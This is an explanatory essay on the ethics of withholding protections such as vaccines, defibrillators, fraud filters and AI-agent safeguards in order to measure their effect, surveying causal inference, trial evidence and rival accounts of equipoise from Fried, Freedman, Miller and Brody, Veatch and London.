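# Equipoise and the ethics of withholding a protection in order to measure it

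## Why measuring a protection can require withholding it

A protection is anything that people rely on to prevent harm. Examples include vaccines, arrests after a domestic assault, filters that remove abusive messages, and checks on the actions of an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, send messages or make payments. A protection built into a technical system is called a safeguard. Most protections have a plausible explanation of how they work, and many have been used for years, but neither establishes how well they work. Measuring a protection means comparing what happens with and without it, and often the only reliable way to do that is to withhold it from some people. Research ethicists have argued since the 1970s about when that is acceptable.

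Suppose a software filter blocks 1,000 actions in a month because they look dangerous. The log lists the time, the account and the rule broken for each one, but nobody can tell from it how many would have done harm, because none of them ran. The filter's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the filter and which nobody can observe.

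Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, described the problem in general terms. For any person or case, let Y(t) be the outcome with the treatment and Y(c) the outcome under the control condition. The effect of the treatment on that case is Y(t) − Y(c). Each case gets only one of the two conditions, so one of the outcomes is always missing, and better record-keeping cannot supply it. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. People sometimes get around it by assuming that conditions stay the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off feels entitled to say what the switch does, because the room seems to be in the same state each time. That assumption looks much weaker if the light has been flickering by itself, and harms to people usually vary on their own in a similar way.

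### What a count of blocks leaves out

A filter that blocks 1,000 actions may prevent far fewer than 1,000 harms. Suppose that 700 of the actions were harmless and the filter misclassified them. Another 200 were attempts at something harmful that would have failed anyway, because the password was wrong or the target file did not exist. The remaining 100 would have done damage, but blocking an action does not remove whatever was driving it, and in 40 of these cases the same damage happens later by a route the filter does not cover. The filter has therefore prevented 60 harms, but its log would look the same if it had prevented 600 or none.

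Implantable defibrillators are a real example of this. They monitor the heartbeat and deliver a shock when they detect a dangerous rhythm, and researchers had treated the number of shocks as a fair proxy for the number of sudden deaths averted. *Prophylactic Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Nonischemic Dilated Cardiomyopathy* (Kadish, Dyer and colleagues, 2004) compared 229 patients who had a device and drug treatment with 229 who had drug treatment alone. Over an average of 29 months, 41 patients received 91 "appropriate" shocks, meaning shocks for the kind of rhythm the device is designed to stop. Another 49 patients received shocks for rhythms that did not require one. Yet the device group had only 11 fewer sudden deaths from arrhythmia than the drug-only group (3 versus 14). There were 28 deaths from all causes in the device group and 40 in the drug-only group, a difference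 that chance could still explain.

The device did prevent sudden deaths, but the count of appropriate shocks overstated how many by a factor of about eight. A later review of the same trial, *Are implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks a surrogate for sudden cardiac death* (2006), reported somewhat different counts (70 appropriate shocks in 33 patients) but also concluded that many of these rhythms would have stopped by themselves. When the reviewers also counted fainting, the two groups had about equal numbers of events, which suggests that some of the rhythms the shocks interrupted would have caused a faint rather than a death.

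### Comparing the protected with the unprotected

If counting blocks will not do, the next idea is to compare people who have the protection with people who do not. The trouble is that people rarely end up with a protection by accident. They choose it, or a doctor or employer chooses it for them, and the reasons for the choice tend to bear on how they would have fared anyway. Holland shows that if a protection has the same effect on everyone, then

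observed difference = true effect + [average Y(c) among the protected − average Y(c) among the unprotected]

The term in brackets is how much the two groups would have differed if neither had had the protection. It can't be calculated from the data, because the data don't show how the protected group would have fared without the protection.

This bias sometimes shows up in an outcome that the protection should not affect. In *Assessing healthy vaccinee effect in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies*, Chemaitelly, Ayoub and colleagues (2025) matched vaccinated people in Qatar with unvaccinated people of the same sex, age band, nationality, recorded illnesses and infection history, then compared deaths from causes other than COVID-19. In the first six months, the vaccinated group had a 65% lower risk of such deaths. The vaccine can hardly have caused that difference. More likely, people who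 were close to death or too frail to travel did not get vaccinated. In the same comparison, estimated protection against severe, critical or fatal COVID-19 was about 96%, which is too large for this bias alone to have produced. But with groups this different, a weak protection would be hard to distinguish from a useless one, which could appear to prevent more than half of all deaths.

The error can also run the other way and make a vaccine look worse than it is. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, reviewed 23 studies of influenza vaccination and found that in 17 of them the vaccinated people had more illness to begin with, which causes this error. Statistical adjustment corrected for some of it. But after adjustment, nine studies still showed a significant benefit outside the flu season, when there was almost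 no virus for the vaccine to work against. Analysts cannot simply subtract a bias when they are unsure of its direction, let alone its size.

### Random assignment and its price

In random assignment, a coin toss or its computer equivalent decides who gets the protection, so nobody chooses. The toss has no connection with anyone's health, wealth or intentions, so on average the two groups will be alike in these respects and in others that nobody thought to record. The people who go without the protection are the control group, and their results are used to estimate what would have happened to the protected group without it. This comparison can estimate the protection's average effect, but not its effect on any one person.

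The original plan for the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, as Meier recounts in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, was to offer the vaccine to second-graders and compare them with children in the first and third grades. Some health departments refused to take part. They wanted volunteers to receive vaccine or salt water at random, with neither the families nor the diagnosing doctors knowing which, and about half of the trial areas did it that way.

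| Group | Children | Polio cases per 100,000 | Paralytic cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 200,745 | 28 | 33 | 0 |
| Salt water | 201,229 | 71 | 115 | 4 |
| Not inoculated | 338,778 | 46 | 121 | 0 |

The children who stayed out of the trial (bottom row) had less polio than those who received salt water, although neither group had the vaccine. Volunteers tended to come from better-off families, which were more affected by polio because where hygiene was poor, most infants were exposed to the virus while their mothers' antibodies still protected them. Comparing vaccinated children with those who stayed out would have put the reduction in polio at about 39%, rather than the roughly 60% found by comparing them with the randomly assigned salt-water group.

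The table also suggests that around 80 of the children in the salt-water group would probably have escaped paralysis if they had received the vaccine. Opponents of the design had objected beforehand that parents could not reasonably accept salt water in place of "a probably helpful vaccine". The control group also had to be large, because the rarer a harm is, the more people have to go without the protection before a trial can reveal much. Polio struck about 50 children in 100,000 in a typical year. Meier calculates that with 40,000 children in each group, a vaccine that halved the disease would have produced roughly 20 cases in the control group and 10 in the vaccinated group, a difference that might be due to chance.

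In software, random withholding usually takes one of two forms. In a holdout, the operator withholds a protection already in use from a randomly chosen share of users or cases. In pass-through, the safeguard flags individual actions for blocking, and the operator lets a random few of them run. Manapat explains the arithmetic with made-up figures in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe. A model flags 100,000 payments out of a million. The company lets through 5% of these at random, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 80,000 frauds and 20,000 false alarms among the flagged payments, but to get that estimate the company allowed 4,000 frauds it could have stopped. Manapat recommends letting through more payments near the cut-off, where the model is least certain,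 and almost none of the obvious frauds, and thinking of the losses as a budget for fraud incurred on purpose.

Fraudsters try again when a card fails, so Manapat recommends allowing or blocking a whole checkout session rather than each payment within it. The operator needs to take similar care with the 1,000 blocked actions. Letting 5% of them run would suggest, within a wide margin of error, that one in ten does harm, or 100 in all. But the filter prevents only 60 of those harms, because the other 40 would happen by another route. To measure this, the operator has to follow up the blocked cases too and count harm from every route in both groups. Harm occurs in 10% of cases where the action ran and 4% where the filter stopped it, a difference of 60 harms across 1,000 actions.

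Chance assignment can go wrong in practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of how access to AI changes human performance, lists several ways this can happen, including control-group members using the AI model anyway. Similarly, in the defibrillator trial, 23 of the 229 patients assigned to drugs alone later received a device. Kadish and colleagues reanalysed deaths from all causes by the treatment patients actually received, and the result barely changed.

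Some protections have been shown to work without being withheld from a comparison group. Meier notes that smallpox vaccine came into use on preliminary evidence, and that its value became clear afterwards. *Fool's-gold science*, an article critical of demands for placebo trials of most vaccines, makes a similar point about the oral polio vaccine, which earned its reputation through huge field trials without placebo groups. Before-and-after evidence can be enough when the effect is much larger than the normal variation in the harm. But polio in the United States varied enormously, and reported cases fell by more than two thirds between 1931 and 1932 without a vaccine.

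### New protections, existing protections and rival versions

Withholding means different things in different experiments, and arguments about it often go wrong because people have different experiments in mind. In a test before rollout, such as the Salk trial, the control group goes without something that nobody outside the experiment can get either. *Fool's-gold science* stresses that there was no way to prevent polio a year before the results came out. The children who received salt water missed a possible benefit but lost nothing they already had.

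Removing a protection already in use is a more serious step than withholding one before rollout, even if there is just as much doubt about whether it works. People in a holdout lose something they would have had if the experimenter had done nothing, and they may be relying on it, perhaps without knowing that it exists.

In a trial that compares two protections, everyone receives one of them. Technology companies call a randomized comparison of two versions of a product or policy an A/B test, and often run such tests without telling the people in them. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) describes a medical equivalent. All 1,500 patients received a defibrillator with randomly assigned settings. The conventional setting triggered treatment when the heart reached 170 beats a minute, and one of the alternatives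 triggered it at 200. Of the patients on the conventional setting, 6.6% died, compared with 3.2% of those on the 200-beat setting. The College treats the result as a hypothesis for further study, but it raises the possibility that a standard setting had been doing harm. Comparisons like this are easier to justify than withholding a protection entirely, but they answer a narrower question. Two versions can perform equally well because both work or because neither does. And if one version is much weaker, the people who get it are effectively unprotected.

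### The moral question in both directions

Withholding a protection that works does immediate harm to particular people. Nobody knows at the start of a trial who they will be, but by the end they can be named, like the four children who died in the salt-water group. Their families can fairly say that random assignment to the other group might have saved them.

Leaving a protection untested also harms people, though they are much harder to identify. Two polio vaccines were used in the 1930s until evidence emerged that at least one had caused paralysis. Meier also records a remark, made when the Salk results came out, that doctors still lacked comparable facts about typhoid vaccine after 50 years of use. A useless protection uses up money and attention and may displace a better one, while a harmful one keeps harming the people who receive it.

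London (2020), in *Equipoise*, argues that forbidding a study can fail to help even the people it is meant to spare. When doctors disagree about two treatments, each side confident in its own, patients outside a trial get one or the other according to where they live, what their insurance covers or who is on call. Forbidding the trial helps none of them and leaves the disagreement unresolved. This argument is persuasive, but it depends on patients already getting one treatment or the other more or less by luck. Where everyone already has the protection, forbidding a holdout does spare the people who would have lost it, provided that it works.

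A reviewer should first ask whether the people who know the evidence are really unsure which option is better, the condition that research ethicists call equipoise, and whether they could find out without withholding anything. If the doubt is real and only withholding will settle it, the reviewer has to ask who would be harmed if the protection turned out to work, how badly, and whether they include bystanders, meaning people outside the experiment whom it can affect. The reviewer should then ask which of them have agreed to the risk. Only then is it worth working out how much harm the experiment will cause and what result should stop it early.

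## How much doubt is needed, and whose

The law professor Charles Fried brought the word "equipoise" into research ethics in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. As London describes it, Fried's problem was that doctors who run trials have two jobs that can conflict. They produce knowledge that helps many future patients, but they also owe each current patient "unqualified fidelity to that patient's health", and random assignment sets their judgement aside. On the usual reading, Fried's solution was that a doctor may let chance decide only when personally uncertain which treatment is better for the patient. The 2003 commentary *Equipoise: Beyond Rehabilitation?* disputes this reading and takes Fried's main point to be that patients have a right to know about a trial and decide for themselves. But the rule about personal uncertainty is the one that later writers attacked, defended and revised.

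### One doctor's doubt

Take a doctor choosing between two drugs for preventing strokes, A and B, who thinks A is 60% likely to be the better one. Among specialists, 70% prefer A and 30% prefer B. Fried expected doctors to weigh possible benefits and harms by their probabilities. Let g be the amount by which A outperforms B if A is better, and l the amount by which it falls short if A is worse. The expected gain from prescribing A is then

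0.6g − 0.4l

If g and l are equal, this comes to 0.2g, so the doctor must prescribe A rather than randomize. Randomizing is acceptable only if l is exactly 1.5g. The split among specialists matters only if it changes the doctor's own mind.

Doubt this finely balanced is rare. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called it "theoretical equipoise" and showed how easily it ends. The early findings that make a trial worth running often give the investigators a preference before anyone enrols. A hunch can do the same, as can a graph in which two survival curves look different, although how different they look depends partly on the scale of the axes. Investigators in one breast cancer trial could not enrol enough patients, and they attributed much of the difficulty to their own lack of equipoise.

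Even perfectly balanced doubt would end with the first results. Suppose a doctor knows that one drug protects 60% of patients and the other 40%, but thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better one. One patient takes A and stays well, and another takes B and has a stroke. The probability of that result is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if A is better and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if B is. After only two patients, the doctor's confidence in A should rise from 50% to 0.36/0.52, or about 69%. Freedman observed that the first pair of cases in a trial contributes as much to the final conclusion as the last pair, so an investigator who worries about enrolling patients near the end should worry just as much near the beginning.

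Many trials let only an independent committee see the results as they come in, which keeps the investigators in doubt. Freedman objected that doctors have a duty to find out whatever bears on a patient's treatment, and he compared agreeing not to look at the results with failing to phone the laboratory for a test result.

London adds that Fried's rule favours the least useful research. If doctors have good evidence that two drugs work equally well, none of them has a preference, and the rule allows a trial to run to the end although it will only confirm what they know. If they suspect that one drug is better, the rule forbids the trial that could show whether they are right.

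### Disagreement among experts

Freedman's solution was to look for doubt in the profession as a whole. Clinical equipoise exists when there is "no consensus within the expert clinical community about the comparative merits" of the treatments. Typically some specialists favour A and others favour B, and each side accepts that the other has some evidence. Freedman also counts disagreement that is about to arise, since specialists may not yet be divided over a new treatment. No individual has to be undecided, and investigators can firmly prefer one treatment as long as they recognise that colleagues they consider responsible and competent prefer the other.

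An ethics committee might ask investigators whether they would want their own families to have the treatment they prefer. Freedman thought they could say yes and still run the trial, because the profession collectively sets the standard for good medicine. Doctors are licensed for mastering the profession's accepted knowledge, and no one could properly accuse a doctor of malpractice for failing to act on a hunch that would not convince colleagues.

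This explains why the doctor does nothing unprofessional, but it is less successful at explaining why the patient has no complaint. A patient whose doctor prefers treatment A may receive B because of the trial. Freedman replies that an equally competent doctor might have prescribed B anyway, and that the patient saw one doctor rather than the other largely by luck. He also thought that a doctor with a decided preference, based on more than a hunch, might have to tell the patient about it and explain that other experts disagree.

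Disagreement alone does not justify a trial. Freedman also required a design that gives good reason to expect that a successful trial would end the disagreement. A study fails this requirement if it is too small to change anyone's mind, or if its conditions are so artificial that practising doctors would ignore the result.

Even a good trial may not settle a dispute once positions have hardened. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, give the example of tolbutamide, a drug doctors widely used to treat pre-diabetes. In 1970 investigators announced strong evidence from a well-run randomized trial that it was ineffective and possibly harmful, but many doctors did not believe them. London and his co-authors suggest that an earlier trial, when the drug had few committed supporters, might have prevented a long controversy. They think the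 best time for a large trial is when a reasonable minority of informed experts has just begun to favour the new option. If they are right, it is better to test a protection before everyone depends on it.

In the stroke example, clinical equipoise permits the trial despite the doctor's 60%, provided that the 30% who prefer B are competent, know the evidence, and could be persuaded by a good result (or could persuade the others).

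### The uncertainty principle

A rival rule, associated with the British epidemiologist Richard Peto, still depends on the individual doctor's doubt but requires much less of it. Peto and Colin Baigent wrote in 1998 that a patient should stay out of a trial if either the doctor or the patient is "reasonably certain" that one of the treatments would be inappropriate for that patient. If neither is that certain, both can have hunches and still take part.

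David Sackett, who endorsed this rule in *Why randomized controlled trials fail but needn't* (2000), had once worked on a trial without it. As a young hospital doctor in Chicago in the early 1960s, he had to enter a woman with severe pneumonia in a trial comparing a new synthetic penicillin with the standard one. He was sure she needed the standard drug, so he secretly injected her with both. If enough of his colleagues had done the same, the two drugs would have looked equally good even if the new one was weaker. Letting him keep her out of the trial would have protected both the patient and the result.

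Sackett treats a hunch as an estimate with a margin of error, like a confidence interval. In his view, a trial is ethical as long as that margin includes the possibility that the preferred treatment is useless or harmful. The doctor in the example, who is 60% confident that A is better, easily meets this condition. The point where reasonable certainty begins is less clear, because it depends on the width of the interval. If the margin is a 95% interval with equal tails, the doctor must stop enrolling patients on reaching 97.5% confidence that A is better. With a 50% interval, which Sackett also allows, the limit is 75%.

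A more basic weakness is that doubt can come from ignorance. If every informed specialist preferred A, a doctor who had not kept up with the evidence might honestly be unsure and go on enrolling patients. Francis Rolleston, of the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, wrote in a letter to a medical journal in 2000 that one person's uncertainty may not be enough to justify a trial. The rule also fails in a sharply divided profession. If 70% of specialists are certain of A and 30% are certain of B, none of them is allowed to enrol patients, even though the drug a patient gets already depends on which specialist they see.

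The table shows whether each rule allows the doctor to enter a patient in the trial, assuming that the stakes are equal either way and that the trial could settle the dispute.

| Case | Fried's rule | Uncertainty principle | Clinical equipoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 60% confident in A, experts split 70 to 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor certain of A, experts split 70 to 30 | No | No | Yes |
| Doctor undecided, all informed experts prefer A | Yes | Yes | No |

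The bottom row is a strong reason for anyone who has to approve an experiment to prefer clinical equipoise, the only one of these rules that stops badly informed people from using their own ignorance to justify one.

### How many experts, and which ones

The philosopher Scott Gelfand argued that clinical equipoise is ambiguous and that, on its best interpretation, it forbids too many trials, which was Freedman's complaint about Fried. Gelfand's later paper, *A partial defense of clinical equipoise* (2019), supports a slightly modified version.

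Freedman's wording can be read in different ways. "No consensus" could describe a profession in which nobody has an opinion, whereas "honest, professional disagreement", a phrase he also uses, seems to require people on both sides. It is also unclear whether experts must disagree now or only would disagree if they knew the evidence. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* takes the second view. The committee studies the protocol and the literature, consults independent experts if necessary, and asks whether expert practitioners would disagree if the evidence were widely known. This seems the better reading, since specialists sometimes disagree only because some of them have not read the latest study. The drawback is that the committee has to predict what experts would think, and it may be wrong.

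There is no agreed figure for how large the minority must be. London and colleagues plot each expert's confidence in A on a scale from 0 to 100% and require a "reasonable minority" on each side of the midpoint. They leave open how large that minority should be, and whether one group's strong conviction should count for more than another's mild preference.

*A statistical framework for quantifying clinical equipoise for individual cases* describes one attempt to put a number on how much doubt a trial needs. Johnson and colleagues presented hypothetical trials to people from many parts of British society and asked how much collective doubt they would accept if they had a vote on an ethics committee. Fewer than 3% thought a trial should go ahead when opinion was more lopsided than 80 to 20, and the researchers recommended that split as the limit. The survey is useful evidence of what the public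 will tolerate, but it doesn't establish what participants are owed.

The same article mentions an alternative rule based on average opinion, which might, for example, allow recruitment only while the average lies between 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that scale measures confidence in A, the two rules can conflict over the same 70 to 30 split. Suppose the 70% who prefer A are each 95% confident in it, and the other 30% are each 40% confident. The trial passes the 80 to 20 rule, but the average is 78.5%, so it fails the averaging rule. If the two groups were instead 55% and 45% confident, the average would be 52% and the trial would pass both. A reviewer told only that experts are split 70 to 30 cannot tell which case applies.

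Equipoise does not require experts to be evenly split. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rejoinder* that if 40% of experts prefer a treatment and may ethically give it to all of their own patients, it cannot be wrong to give trial participants some chance of receiving it. This is convincing where doctors already prescribe both treatments. But the same reasoning would apply if only 5% of experts preferred the treatment, provided they were competent and had looked at the evidence. The argument therefore sets no minimum, and much depends on who counts as an expert.

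Freedman discussed Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy whose supporters wanted a clinical trial. He held that when a treatment has no support in the expert clinical community, clinical equipoise does not exist and a trial would be unethical, however many people outside that community believe in it. This prevents people from using political pressure to manufacture a dispute. But it also gives considerable power to whoever decides who counts as an expert, because they can eliminate a disagreement by excluding the dissenters.

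Fred Gifford, a philosopher and critic of clinical equipoise, argues that whose opinions count, and how, depends on why expert disagreement matters. If colleagues' opinions matter because they are evidence about which drug is better, a doctor should follow the weight of opinion, which favours drug A if experts prefer it by 70 to 30. If they matter because they determine what patients would receive outside the trial, the relevant group is all the doctors who prescribe these drugs, expert or not. Neither reason straightforwardly supports a rule that lets a trial continue as long as a respectable minority of experts disagrees.

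Gifford's point is a good one, but a committee can ask the minority for its reasons as well as count how many specialists hold each view. If a tenth of specialists have a specific objection that the trial could test, that is a better reason to run it than if a third prefer B out of habit.

### When results start to arrive

Gifford's most serious objection to clinical equipoise is that it can require a trial to stop before the evidence is strong enough to change policy. A doctor deciding what to give today's patient should choose whichever drug looks better, even if the evidence is thin. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug needs firmer evidence, because a mistake would affect far more people. Clinical equipoise ends when the last sceptic comes to favour the same drug as everyone else, but that sceptic may favour it only slightly, and all of them may agree that the evidence is still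 too weak to change policy.

The figures used earlier show how wide this gap can be. Each pair of patients in which A succeeds and B fails multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.25 (0.36 divided by 0.16). An expert who began by giving A a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, needs only two such pairs to start leaning towards A. A conventional test at the 5% level requires at least six, with no pairs in which B succeeds and A fails. If nobody was more sceptical than this expert, clinical equipoise could end when the trial had barely started. Gifford's extreme case is a profession whose members are all exactly undecided for the same reasons, so the smallest piece of evidence would sway everyone at once.

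London and colleagues reply that Gifford underestimates how much experts differ. People who doubt a new approach may want more evidence than its supporters do, or a different kind of evidence. A drug can produce impressive early results and still have a rare, fatal side effect that takes longer to appear, which gives doctors and regulators a reason to wait. The calculation partly supports this reply, since an expert who started out giving A only a 1% chance would need six favourable pairs, as many as the statistical test requires.

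This defence works only if some experts are very hard to persuade, and Freedman limited how stubborn they could be. He held that equipoise has ended once no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour the losing treatment. Gifford therefore seems right that clinical equipoise may end before the trial has produced the evidence policy-makers need. It will probably last long enough if informed experts have strong and varied doubts, but may not if their doubts are mild. A committee can ask in advance what result would change the minority's mind, and whether the same result would be enough to change practice. If it would not, the investigators need another justification for continuing past that result, and they should have it before they enrol anyone.

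Despite these problems, clinical equipoise is still widely used. In *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) consider it central to judging conventional trials, but much harder to apply to trials that add treatments or change the assignment odds partway through. Some ethicists would abandon it, but it can still stop a study. Ethical concerns centred on equipoise halted a hepatitis B vaccine trial that the US Department of Health and Human Services was planning in Guinea-Bissau, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*.

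### Keeping both requirements

Paul Miller and Charles Weijer argued in *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) that we can keep both Fried's rule and Freedman's, because they answer different questions. An ethics committee uses clinical equipoise, Freedman's rule, to decide whether society should allow a trial. A doctor then needs something like Fried's rule to decide whether to offer the trial to a particular patient. The committee decides before anyone enrols, so it cannot know that one of the patients will have a kidney condition that makes drug B dangerous.

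If Fried's rule were applied literally at the second stage, all its old problems would return, and the doctor at 60% could not enrol anyone. Miller and Weijer avoid this with a more lenient test, which London quotes from their later work. A doctor may offer the trial unless the doctor both believes that doing so would be medically irresponsible and has evidence for this that ought to convince colleagues. Under this test, the doctor at 60% may enrol patients, and so may a doctor who is certain of A because of a hunch.

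London argues that the lenient test fails on either reading. If it requires less of doctors than their ordinary duty to patients, it does not reconcile trials with that duty, which was the reason for adding it. If it requires just as much, it is hard to see how it differs from Fried's rule. He also imagines a profession so divided that each side considers the other's treatment irresponsible, and no doctor could therefore enrol anyone. This second objection seems less damaging, because Miller and Weijer require evidence that ought to convince colleagues, and perhaps neither side has it if the other has seen the same evidence and reasonably rejected it. The first is harder to answer, because the more the test depends on what would convince colleagues, the less it depends on the doctor's own judgement, which Fried wanted to protect.

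London suggests asking the question about experts separately for each patient. Before assigning the patient with the kidney condition, the investigators would ask whether a reasonable minority of specialists would recommend B for that person. This would catch the dangerous case without relying on a single doctor's opinion. Gifford also rejected Miller and Weijer's attempt to combine the two rules. In *Revisiting Equipoise* (2007), the pair acknowledged that they largely agreed with him but argued that his objections were unfounded and were no reason for "pulling the plug" on clinical equipoise.

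Whichever side of that argument is correct, Miller and Weijer are right that approving a trial does not settle who should be in it. An operator might have good reason to withhold a filter from a random sample of accounts and still need to exclude from the trial an account that someone is trying to break into.

### What it means to believe that a protection works

Suppose the operator of a filter believes it prevents harm and wants to withhold it from a random 5% of cases to measure how much. If Fried's rule is extended from doctors to operators, that belief is enough to forbid the experiment. Oddly, the rule would then let an operator test the filter if they had never given it much thought, but not if they had studied it carefully and concluded that it probably worked.

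The uncertainty principle would allow the experiment unless the operator was reasonably certain that going without the filter would be wrong for the cases concerned. But operators can be sincerely unsure because they have not looked for evidence. Some also have a motive to remain unsure whether the filter does any good, because it annoys customers when it blocks legitimate actions.

Clinical equipoise depends on whether informed people disagree about the filter's effectiveness, not on what the operator believes. The operator may be confident in the filter when informed people outside the company seriously doubt it, or have private doubts when those people agree that it works. "Believed protective" is therefore an incomplete description unless it states who believes this and on what evidence.

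The lack of a controlled trial does not mean that experts are divided over whether a protection works. They may have good reasons to agree about a protection that nobody has tested in a randomized trial, including knowledge of how it works and long experience of what happened before it existed. The operator might still argue that nobody knows whether the filter works because nobody has run a controlled test. Some definitions of equipoise seem to support this. *Determining Research through Underdetermined Treatment* (Schwab, 2004) describes treatments as being in equipoise when the available evidence does not indicate which is best, which is trivially true when there is no evidence at all. But Freedman noticed that the phrase "we do not know" can easily mislead patients. They take it to mean that no evidence leans either way, when the investigator may mean only that no controlled study has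 yet reached statistical significance.

Sometimes experts have no opinion because they have almost no evidence. London and colleagues think that a randomized trial may be premature then, since a little preliminary research could change many minds at less risk. For the filter, that research might mean asking independent specialists to examine a sample of the actions it blocked. If they still disagree about whether the filter prevents much harm, and the proposed experiment is good enough to settle the question, there is a case for clinical equipoise. If no one outside the company has examined the filter, the operator cannot yet claim that experts disagree about it.

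## Tests for people who are not anyone's doctor

Suppose a city with 200 speed cameras switches off 100 of them, chosen at random, for a year to find out whether the cameras prevent injuries. The people running this experiment have no patients, so they don't face Fried's problem of a doctor's divided loyalty, and it is unclear why they should care about Freedman's solution to it. But a pedestrian on one of those roads can be harmed as badly as a patient who gets the worse drug. Alex John London points out that if equipoise rests on a doctor's duty, the same experiment with the same risks must meet different standards depending on whether a physician is in charge. That difference seems arbitrary, so either the requirement has another basis, which also binds police forces, governments and companies, or doctors don't need to meet it either.

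### Research is not treatment

Franklin Miller (not the Paul Miller who defended equipoise with Charles Weijer) and Howard Brody thought that doctors could do without equipoise. In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), they argued that the ethics of research and the ethics of treatment are fundamentally different. Their later article, *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007), describes a typical trial, in which a doctor gives the patient a randomly chosen drug without knowing which one it is. No good doctor does this in ordinary care, which requires a judgement about what is best for the particular patient even when experts disagree about the drugs. If researchers owed participants everything that doctors owe patients, all randomized, blinded trials would be wrong. Miller and Brody think that many of these trials are acceptable, so they conclude that researchers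 must owe participants something different.

They also think that equipoise owes much of its appeal to a confusion between two principles. The "honest null hypothesis" is the principle that a trial needs a worthwhile question whose answer nobody knows. "No inferior treatment" is the principle that researchers must not assign anyone to an option known to be worse than standard treatment. The first is hard to dispute, but the second does not follow from it. Suppose researchers test a new antidepressant against a placebo. They don't know whether the drug will do better, so the trial meets the first principle, but established drugs could help the people who get the placebo. The researchers could compare the new drug with an established one instead. But depression comes and goes, and many patients improve on a placebo, so equal results would not show that either drug had worked.

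Miller and Brody's third argument concerns procedures that don't benefit participants, such as extra blood tests and brain scans. Weijer requires equipoise only for treatments. Other procedures are acceptable if researchers minimize the risks and the knowledge gained makes those risks reasonable. Miller and Brody compare two six-week studies of people with major depression. One tests a new drug against a placebo, and the other scans the brains of untreated people to learn about the illness. Both involve the risk of going without treatment, but Weijer's approach rules out the first and might allow the second.

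Miller and Brody would ask of every risk whether the participant stands to gain anything that compensates for it and, if not, whether the risk is excessive and whether the knowledge justifies it. The study must also have a sound method, independent review, fair selection of participants and informed consent. They describe these requirements as safeguards against exploitation, and valuable results cannot make an otherwise unacceptable risk acceptable. Within these limits, researchers may even infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine, provided that the infection clears up on its own or a drug can cure it.

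Nothing in this test depends on medicine, so a police force or a company could use it. Its weakness is the word "excessive". Miller and Brody admit that their account of exploitation is thin, and they want reviewers to look closely at the details of each study. That is sensible, but two conscientious reviewers could do this and still disagree about the speed cameras, with no way to settle the disagreement.

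### Consent in place of equipoise

Robert Veatch (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Equipoise*, went further and argued that nobody needs to be in equipoise, including the participant. Whether a treatment's effects are good or bad depends partly on what the patient values. A bald man who hates nausea may strongly prefer a cancer drug that causes hair loss to one that causes vomiting, even if doctors consider them equally good. Scientific doubt is also not enough to justify a trial. Suppose scientists cannot tell whether a cheap, safe pill or open-heart surgery is better at correcting an irregular heartbeat. If their doubt is perfectly balanced, any rational patient would choose the pill rather than let chance decide.

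Veatch's own test is "adequately informed, free, and unexploited consent". People can take part even if they prefer one of the treatments, just as a kidney donor accepts an operation for someone else's benefit, but they must know what the experts think and what the results so far suggest. If no informed person volunteers, the study cannot go ahead, so nobody has to forbid it.

This might solve Gifford's problem of trials that lose equipoise before they have proved anything. Someone who at first preferred the drug that is doing worse may become undecided just as the experts settle on the other one, and could then join without sacrificing anything. Veatch accepts that such volunteers may be unrepresentative. He rejects Emily Evans and Alex London's rule that a patient may no longer take part once expert clinicians reasonably agree on which treatment is better for that patient.

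Douglas MacKay (2018) replied in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (randomized controlled trials) that consent alone does not protect people well, because they often misunderstand research and judge poorly whether taking part is a good idea for them. He added that some experiments may not need consent, because the risk is low or because the institution has the authority to change its rules without asking. In others, asking would spoil the result, since people may behave differently when they know about the study.

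The first reply seems hasty, because people make many serious decisions on poor information without anyone overruling them. But consent is hard to apply to shared protections. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial without losing anything, whereas a pedestrian can avoid the camera experiment only by avoiding the roads. Veatch's test, applied strictly, would forbid almost any such experiment, including those that every expert considered harmless.

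### Equal concern for basic interests

London keeps equipoise but gives it a different foundation. His Principle of Equal Concern is that research must not undermine any participant's standing as the moral and political equal of the other participants and of the community it serves. To make this usable, he borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. People have different personal interests, because they want different things from life. But they share a basic interest in having the health, mental capacities and freedom they need to form and pursue any plan of life. An experiment has to meet three conditions:

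1. Every risk to participants must be necessary for producing information that would help a social system, such as a health service, to protect people's basic interests.
2. If something threatens a participant's basic interests, the participant must get protection that at least a reasonable minority of the relevant experts would consider the best response.
3. Any risk to basic interests that brings the participant no direct benefit must be no greater than society allows in comparable public service, such as volunteer firefighting.

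The second condition is Freedman's rule applied where no doctor is involved. For a road hazard, the relevant experts would be people who study road safety. London applies the condition to each person separately, and it can be met when experts are uncertain, as well as when they disagree, about whether another available option would be better.

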